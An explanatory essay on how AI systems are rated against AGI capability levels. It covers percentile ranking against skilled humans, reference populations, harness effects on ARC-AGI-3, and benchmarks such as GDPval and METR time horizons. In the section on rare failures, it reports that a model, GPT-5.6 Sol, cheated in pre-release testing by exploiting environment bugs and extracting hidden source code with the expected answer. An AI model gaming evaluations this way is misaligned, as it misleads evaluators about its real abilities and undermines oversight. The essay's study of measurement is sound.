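# Why AGI capability levels are agreed only in hindsight, and what hindsight can be used for

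## What does it mean to say that an AI system has reached an AGI level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion but be unable to write a letter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

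An AGI level is a step on a scale of general capability. A single threshold suits current systems badly, since one model may write expert code and fail at puzzles that most people find easy, so some researchers have proposed scales with several levels. They took the idea from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which sorts vehicles into six levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that at Level 0, the lowest, the human driver does everything.

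### The Levels of AGI scale

Most of the debate refers to Levels of AGI, a scale that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Position*, the conference version of the paper. They rate a system on two dimensions. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Todd expresses the same idea in *Do we already have AGI?* by asking how many tasks on a long list the system can do and how well it does each.

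Performance has six grades, but generality has only two, narrow and general, which is coarse for a dimension that is supposed to matter as much as performance.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | General systems, when the authors wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator, compiler | people doing tasks through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
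| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A system's skilled-adult percentile is the percentage of adults with the relevant skill whom it outperforms. For English writing, the reference population, meaning the people with whom the system is compared, includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The reference population is unskilled people at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and everybody at Level 5. Converting test scores into these percentiles is a separate problem.

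The first version of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso". A later version renamed it "Exceptional", following a 2025 safety paper by colleagues at Google DeepMind that had adopted the word. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile. Both names are still in use, and "Virtuoso AGI" and "Exceptional AGI" refer to the same level.

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of the day Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Models have improved enormously since, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses "AGI"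 to mean Competent AGI, still describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

A system with such a mix of very strong and very weak abilities has an uneven, or "jagged", profile. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and about one below it on a set of visual puzzles. The paper suggests thinking of an AGI level as a floor, with spikes of ability rising above it. This picture helps, but taken literally it is stricter than the original wording, because a floor lies at the system's worst failure, while "most tasks" allows a few bad ones.

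The scale sets no limit on how many tasks a Competent AGI may fail. Morris and colleagues expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of the relevant tasks, but probably not all of them, since individual people are not good at everything either. They leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no institution or procedure governs how the levels or their tests would change. Other researchers have developed different measures, such as the single score from 0% to 100% in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

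### Potential, not deployment

Morris and colleagues drew up the scale after comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter. They came away with six principles that any definition ought to respect:

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Consciousness and human-like thinking are not requirements.
2. Count both generality and performance.
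3. Count cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. Do not require a robot body.
4. Look at potential, not deployment.
5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, even where a machine cannot easily score them.
6. Describe a path with several steps rather than one endpoint.

The fourth, which matters most here, holds that demonstrating the required tasks at the required performance should be enough to declare a system an AGI, even if it hasn't been released. For example, if AGI were defined by the amount of human labour that AI has actually replaced, no system would qualify before companies had put it to work. The paper argues for defining it instead by the capacity to replace that labour, which a test might show beforehand, because law, public acceptance, ethics and safety worries can each keep a capable system out of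 use.

Many people expect that we will recognise AGI only in retrospect, as Shehu suspects in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, though he personally thought it was already here (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that people can only meaningfully judge a system to be AGI after its release. Their reason is that AGI is significant because of its presumed impacts, and the link between a system's properties and its impacts is loose and depends on the setting in which people use it. Whether a system will transform anything is therefore still undetermined on the day of its release.

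Shehu's suspicion and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument conflict with the fourth principle in different ways. Shehu's suspicion is about recognition, so it allows that a system might be an AGI in March even if nobody agrees until years later. It casts doubt only on the practical half of the principle, the hope that a demonstration will settle whether the system is an AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is anything in March for a demonstration to settle.

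Morris and colleagues seem to have the better case for leaving impacts out of the definition. If impacts were included, a system's level would change with licensing law and the price of electricity while the system itself stayed the same. A law barring a model from practising medicine does not make it worse at diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a level defined without impacts is no longer what anyone cared about. That fairly questions why levels matter, but it gives little reason to think that a system gains an ability only when people use it.

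Shehu's doubt is harder to dismiss, and *Position* gives it some support. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but concedes that it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A market had even developed in which skilled users sold prompts to others. *Position* concludes that tests should approximate performance in deployment rather than under ideal conditions. A tester can try to do that before release by recruiting ordinary users, but must still guess what ordinary use will look like.

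### What a demonstration consists of

Arguments about such demonstrations often use three technical terms. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its full ability, through prompts (as the DALL-E 2 prompt sellers did), tools or further training. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

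The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Which of these scores should count as Astra's? Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this is awkward, because a model then becomes more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, described in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), instead runs every model through the same harness on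 nine benchmarks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may miss some of a model's ability, as Astra's lower score suggests.

It also takes more evidence to show that a system has reached a given level than to show that it has not. Morris and colleagues write that a system can be shown to fall short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. To show that it has reached the level, they say, testers must keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. They therefore want a "living" benchmark that grows over time, but they did not supply one. Wide use, meaning use by many independent people on tasks that the developer did not choose, produces such new tasks without anyone organising it, which is one reason people expect it to bring agreement.

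### Three dates

When someone asks when a system reached a level, the question may be about any of three dates.

- The ability date is when the system could first perform at that level.
- The evidence date is when good evidence of this first existed.
- The agreement date is when most experts came to accept it.

The fourth principle ties a level to the ability date, whereas Shehu's suspicion is about the agreement date. Retrospective recognition involves both dates, because experts agree at the later one that a system had already reached the level at the earlier one.

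An ability date depends on what counts as the system. If the adapter is part of the system, Astra with it and Astra without it are two systems and may have different ability dates. If only the model counts, there is one ability date, and the adapter only improved the evidence for it. Either convention works if we keep to it throughout an argument.

The evidence date depends on who holds the evidence. Around the time of the Astra dispute, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof. A developer can therefore know a lot about a system that outsiders haven't been able to test, and the developer's evidence date may be months earlier than everyone else's.

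Agreement usually follows the evidence, but it may never come. Experts might agree on every fact about a system and still place it at different levels because they define the levels differently. AGI Society states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Experts might also agree too early because of impressive demonstrations and later have to change their minds.

### Two uses of a level

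People use levels for description and for precaution. The descriptive uses are reporting where a system stands, comparing it with another and writing the history of the field. Morris and colleagues had these uses in mind when they proposed that developers publish the mixture of levels each model shows across different tasks. The precautionary use is deciding when to act, for example when to tighten security or hold back a release.

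The scale was meant to serve both purposes. It links risks to its levels, with job displacement likely at Expert AGI and the most extreme dangers at Exceptional AGI and above. But the two purposes do not need the same date. A historian can wait for the agreement date and then work backwards, while safeguards need to be in place by the ability date, whatever the experts think by then.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" in which work on safeguards against severe harms has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary. They chose to prepare for Exceptional AGI (Level 4) and thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Their plan uses the level as a target for preparation, which is possible before its ability date and does not require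 anyone to declare that a system has reached it.

Some doubt that a general level should trigger precautions at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that policy should depend on particular dangerous capabilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could threaten national security yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Levels of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so that example does not count against it, but the broader problem of uneven capabilities does. A model whose weakest abilities keep it at Emerging overall could still be Exceptional at virology, and its overall level would not show this. Developers' safety policies rely on separate capability thresholds, or risk tiers, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports applying safeguards before a model reaches them.

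## How is a system ranked against skilled humans?

The thresholds in Levels of AGI are percentiles, but Morris and colleagues did not publish a procedure for calculating them. Their definitions imply one with five steps:

1. Choose the tasks.
2. For each task, decide who belongs to the reference population and recruit a sample of those people.
3. Give the task to the sample and to the system under stated conditions, and score all the work in the same way.
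4. Work out the system's percentile, which is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.
5. Combine the percentiles from all the tasks into a level.

Step 4 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that 200 translators take a test and that 150 of them score below the system, 20 level with it and 30 above. The system has outperformed 150 people out of 200, so it is at the 75th percentile. The tester also has to choose how to count ties. Counting them as wins would put the system at the 85th percentile, and counting them as half a win would put it at the 80th. Few people tie on a finely graded test, but ties could decide the system's level on a test that most people simply pass or fail.

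### From ten percentiles to one level

Suppose testers have finished the first four steps for ten tasks, and the system's percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 40 and 10. It reaches the 99th percentile on one task, the 90th on five and the 50th on eight. Its level now depends on how many tasks it must reach the level's percentile on.

| Share of tasks that must reach the level's percentile | Tasks needed out of ten | Highest level reached |
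|---|---|---|
| half | 5 | Expert |
| more than half | 6 | Competent |
| nine tenths | 9 | Emerging |

In this example, three people could accept the same measurements and still disagree about the system's level. One could call it Expert, another Competent and a third Emerging, each correctly applying their own rule.

Morris and colleagues don't choose between such rules. In one place they let testers assume a system has reached a level once it passes the majority of a benchmark, which suggests the second row of the table. Elsewhere they expect a very high percentage, which suggests the third row, and they mention 90% only as an example.

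They also leave the task list open, which matters as much as the rule, because the number of tasks depends on how finely the testers divide the work. Suppose the system's best task is translation, and the testers replace it with translation from French, from Hindi and from Japanese. If the system is at the 99th percentile on all three, it now reaches the 90th percentile on seven tasks out of twelve, which makes it Expert under the more-than-half rule. If the testers had divided its worst task into three instead, it would reach the 90th percentile on five out of twelve and would no longer be Expert even under the most lenient rule. Weighting the tasks by importance would help, but the testers would have to agree on the weights.

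Averaging the percentiles doesn't solve the problem either. The average here is 73.3, which seems well within the Competent range, even though about nine in ten skilled adults do better than the system at one of the tasks.

### Choosing the people

The median adult skilled in English writing is not a professional writer, whereas nearly all adults skilled in radiology are specialists. A "Competent" system must therefore match an ordinary adult at writing but an ordinary specialist at radiology. This may be sensible, but it means somebody has to decide, for every task, how much ability a person needs to count as skilled.

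Raters can easily compare a system with the wrong group of people. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people are able to draw. But most people draw badly, and under the scale's own rule, the comparison should be with people who can draw.

A dispute about GPT-4 shows how much a system's percentile can depend on the people it is compared with. OpenAI reported at the model's launch in March 2023 that it had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states take to qualify as lawyers. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated the percentile. He kept the reported score of 298 and changed only the people he compared it with.

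| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple-choice part | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first row appears to be the source of the top-10% figure. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports Martínez's objection that this figure overstated the model's rank, because most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The July figure still includes some people who are retaking the exam. Martínez had no published percentiles for first-time takers, so he estimated them from the group's national average score (287.6) and a spread of scores inferred from New York's pass rate, assuming that scores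 follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time takers, including everyone who failed. Among those who passed, it therefore beat 31 out of 69, or 45%. In general, removing a share *f* of the reference population, all of whom the system had outperformed, lowers its percentile from *p* to (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile for this group rather than the 45th, and his conversion table shows 48 for a slightly higher score of 300.

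According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who had first estimated GPT-4's percentile rejected the figure of 68. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Comparing GPT-4 with other candidates shows how it would have fared as a candidate. Placing it on the Levels of AGI scale requires a comparison with adults who have the skill, and the nearest available group is the people who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 was just short of Competent overall, although its result had sounded like Expert performance. It was far short of Competent on the written part, which more closely resembles what lawyers do.

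GPT-4's rank on the exam moved by about 45 percentile points when the reference population changed, although its answers stayed the same. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its rank among lawyers no longer matters much, but changing the reference population can shift any model's rank in this way.

### Stating the conditions

The bar exam also illustrates the third step. Official graders of the written part receive training, follow a detailed scoring guide and first mark a shared set of sample essays so that they apply the same standard. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers reported no such guide or training and compared the answers with examples of good ones from Maryland. Martínez estimated that if the lawyers' scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's written work would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

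He also reran the multiple-choice part with different prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given tailored instructions and several worked examples. Among people who had passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Where many people have similar scores, a small difference in score makes a large difference in percentile. The Competent threshold lies in the middle of the distribution, so it is particularly sensitive to how much effort testers put into eliciting a system's best performance.

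Burnell and colleagues recommend giving the people being tested the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues are less sure about tools and think that whether people should have them may depend on the task. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace.

This works for cars but causes trouble on a scale of general capability. If the people may use the latest AI models, the reference population improves with every release and the threshold rises. They might even use the system being tested. A person who uses it well will rarely do worse than the system does alone, so the system might never pass the median, however capable it became. To keep the same meaning over time, a level needs a fixed baseline, such as professionals with the tools of a stated year.

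Effort is harder to standardise. Law graduates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark, as Martínez notes, so the top percentiles of a bar exam partly reflect who kept studying after they knew enough to pass. Paid volunteers with nothing at stake may stop trying even sooner, which would inflate the ranking of any system compared with them.

### How many people are enough?

Even with the right people and fair conditions, a sample gives only an estimate. If a system beats 99 of 100 randomly chosen skilled adults, its estimated rank is the 99th percentile, which would count as Exceptional performance, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of all skilled adults it would beat runs from about 94.6% to 99.97%. The result is therefore consistent with a system that loses to one skilled adult in 18 and with one that loses to one in about 4,000.

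Lower thresholds have the same problem. Beating 90 people out of 100 gives an interval of about 82.4% to 95.1%. In the worked example, the Expert rating under the half-the-tasks rule depends on all five of the strongest tasks, and the system is at exactly the 90th percentile on one of them. If its true percentile on that task is 90 and the testers repeat the task with 100 new people, the system will beat fewer than 90 of them about 42% of the time and lose its Expert rating.

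Larger samples shrink the interval, but even a system that beats everyone in the sample needs 368 people to bring the lower end of the interval to 99%, and the testers must find that many skilled adults for each task. No sample can establish superhuman performance, which means being better than every human, because the best person in the world is unlikely to be in it. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in their sample, but note a related difficulty, that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Chess avoids this because its rankings identify the best players, but few other skills have such rankings.

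A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the testers sampled at random from the right population, which they rarely can. Comparing GPT-4 with more February bar exam takers would have made its percentile more precise, but the figure would still have been wrong.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged that existing measures of progress towards AGI covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They replaced the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several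 of these.

Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms, and they plot the results as a cognitive profile. The proposal keeps the ten results separate instead of merging them into a level, so it needs no rule for how many tasks are enough.

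Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to isolate particular abilities and to vary in difficulty and format. They also want the tasks held out, or kept private, so that no system can have seen the answers in training. Outsiders cannot inspect a private test, so the protocol calls for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

Burnell and colleagues' proposal differs most from Levels of AGI in its human sample, even though Morris and Legg worked on both papers. Levels of AGI compares a system with skilled adults, a different group for each task. Burnell and colleagues propose one demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability and the knowledge people usually acquire through schooling and adult life.

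On the older scale, "above the median" means better than half of the people who have a skill, while on the new one it means better than half of educated adults, many of whom may not have the skill at all. If one adult in five has a skill, and everyone who has it outscores everyone who doesn't, then the median adult is unskilled. By the formula from the bar exam, a system at the 85th percentile of all adults is then only at the 25th percentile of skilled ones. It has to reach the 90th percentile of all adults to match the skilled median, and the 98th to count as Expert.

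How much this matters depends on the faculty. Almost everybody can pay attention and remember things, so the two medians should be close for attention and memory. But Burnell and colleagues define problem solving as finding solutions to domain-specific problems, and most adults have never worked in any given domain. A system could beat the median adult at problems in tax law, organic chemistry and structural engineering and still be worse than nearly everyone who works in those fields.

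In another way, the new standard is more demanding. According to the paper, a system that falls below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. *Levels of AGI* would allow at least a few failures.

The paper also says that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it may be a different half each time. If the faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, though still well below half. The paper also claims that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. That claim is much better supported, because at most 1% of people beat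 such a system on each faculty, so at least 90% beat it on none.

Burnell and colleagues ask testers to report the uncertainty around every estimate. They name three main sources: poor tasks, tasks that fail to measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, which may give very different answers to the same question. The human sample adds further error. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

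### Comparison with working professionals

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests of faculties can't replace tests of actual work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of actual work built by OpenAI. It covers 44 well-paid or populous occupations in which people work mainly on computers, from film editors to compliance officers. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

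Another professional from the same occupation grades the model by reading the request, comparing the human's work with the model's, both unlabelled, and deciding which is better. A single comparison took over an hour. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, each model had three attempts at each task and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from 2025, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score rose from just under parity with experienced professionals to far above it in about seven months.

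These win rates, measured over many tasks, resemble average percentiles, because a percentile is the chance of beating a randomly chosen member of the reference population. But the headline figure counts ties as wins, which raises it. The professionals were also more experienced than the typical skilled adult, which probably lowers it. And each task has only one human product to beat, which might come from an excellent accountant or a mediocre one.

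The average also doesn't show how performance varied across tasks, but it does limit the possibilities. If every task had the same number of comparisons, GPT-5.5 could average 84.9% only if, on at least 70% of the tasks, graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in at least half of the comparisons. With a smaller share, even perfect results on those tasks could not have produced the average. This is decent evidence of Competent performance at self-contained office work if the level requires success on more than half of tasks, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.5 would meet a nine-tenths requirement. The average doesn't establish a minimum share of tasks with Expert performance, because a model could average 84.9% without reaching 90% on any task.

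Disagreement among human graders, who agreed with each other only 71% of the time, also limits how high a model can score. If graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. The real ceiling must be higher, because graders agree more often when one piece of work is plainly better, and ties count in the model's favour. Still, scores in the mid-80s may be close to the highest this kind of grading can produce. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI presents as better at difficult work, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

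Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models might surpass the human baseline and suggested replacing it with the work of stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the public tasks to rate models on the Elo scale, a chess system that ranks contestants by their results in paired contests. In its usual form, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. The scale has no maximum score, so it can still rank models as they improve. But an Elo rating is relative to the other contestants, so it cannot place a model at any percentile of skilled adults unless human work is included.

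Blind grading was imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from files but left the style unchanged, so graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their frequent em dashes or Grok by its references to itself as Grok. Graders also weighed appearance alongside accuracy. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Clients care about layout, so weighing it is realistic, but a model can gain rank without getting better at the substance of the job.

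GDPval's most serious limitation is that each request comes with its full context and the model answers only once. In most jobs, people first have to find out what the task is, ask colleagues, use the company's own software and draw on unwritten knowledge. GDPval excludes nearly all of this. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the requests, the models did worse.

GPT-6 Astra had no published GDPval score at its launch in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on other tests of professional and computer work, including Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The people tested were puzzle players rather than skilled professionals, and the comparison measured only the number of actions used in one kind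 of task.

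## What does wide use reveal that tests before release miss?

### Tasks that nobody listed

The tests described so far all start from a list of tasks, and no list can cover everything that a general system might do. It is therefore easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, proposed five tasks for judging whether a system is an AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing them would show that it is. AGI Society notes that OpenAI has since used GPT-6 Astra to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof. This meets the last task on Marcus's list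 to an extremely high standard, but it is little evidence that Astra can understand a film.

If we read a level as a floor, one failure on an ordinary task refutes the claim that a system has reached it. Under the "most tasks" wording, a failure counts only in proportion to the share of ordinary work it represents. Testers could still check such a level easily if they could draw tasks at random from everything people do. If the level required success on nine tenths of tasks, six failures in a random sample of 20 would be strong evidence that a system fell short, because a system that met the requirement would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Success on 29 random tasks in a row would confirm the level with 95% confidence.

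But nobody can draw such a sample. Testers choose tasks they can think of, write down and score, and success on those is weak evidence about other tasks.

People who use a system for their own purposes make far more requests than a test contains, so they can run into rare failures that the test misses. If one request in 10,000 is of a kind that the system always gets wrong, a test of 1,320 tasks, the size of GDPval, has an 88% chance of including no such requests, even if the testers draw the tasks at random from real requests. A million real requests would include about a hundred. Testers can also learn from wide use how common such requests are, which they need to know before deciding whether a weakness is ordinary or too odd to matter.

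Some failures involve duties that few testers would think to list. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave carelessly, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

### Prompts and harnesses

Users can also find that a system is better than its tests suggested. The classic example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google added "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave an OpenAI model that was already on sale. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 10% to about 41%, so tests that asked the same model for the answer directly had underestimated it.

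GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ mainly because the model could remember more in one test setup than in the other. In each game, the model sees the board, chooses an action and sees the board again, sometimes for hundreds of turns. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, but not the private reasoning behind its actions. The other harness, called the provider adapter, preserves that reasoning and also uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

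The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. With it, Astra did better on the lowest setting than it ever did in the standard harness.

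The discovery began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the score puzzled the company, because the model had settled a famous conjecture in graph theory. Outsiders had also streamed it beating the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's staff reviewed the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, and also dropped its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When the staff retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

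Use of the model therefore helped show that the test score was too low, but the explanation came from examining the test. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT, so they weren't obscure.

The adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people, because the roughly 500 members of the public who played the games for ARC Prize could remember their thinking from the previous move. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it puts every company's model under the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It also ran Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, which Astra used to build a maze solver and other tools for particular games. That result measures the model and its tools together, whereas the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

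### Rare failures

A system that can do a task may not do it every time, and a test of ordinary size reveals little about rare failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). By the 95% interval used earlier for human samples, 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.2%. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would complete all 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time. If a million people then each gave it one task a day, about 1,000 people would see it fail each day.

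METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes reliability in its main measure of ability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

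For Astra, Huxiu reports 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Requiring four successes in five instead of one in two thus shortens the tasks by a factor of ten. A logistic curve through both points has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / 12 hours)^0.59),

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. It gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% reliability and about 20 seconds at 99%. Nobody should take the last figure literally, because it lies far outside the range of the two points. METR does not report 99% horizons at all, on the grounds that they would require many more tasks, very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the steepness of the curve shows how little a 12-hour horizon promises about dependable work.

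Astra's horizon also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though on a different set of tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate may fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running each task several times exposes inconsistency, but finding the tasks a model always fails requires a wider range of tasks, which a large population of users supplies.

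Long horizons are also becoming hard to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Astra's reported horizon is not far below that. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and those of older models by less. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated when METR (2026) tested it before its release, exploiting bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

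### Paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained, like GDPval's, and a computer can score them. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is assessed as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. Scale Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio production and web applications. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project and a mean of 28.9.

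An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

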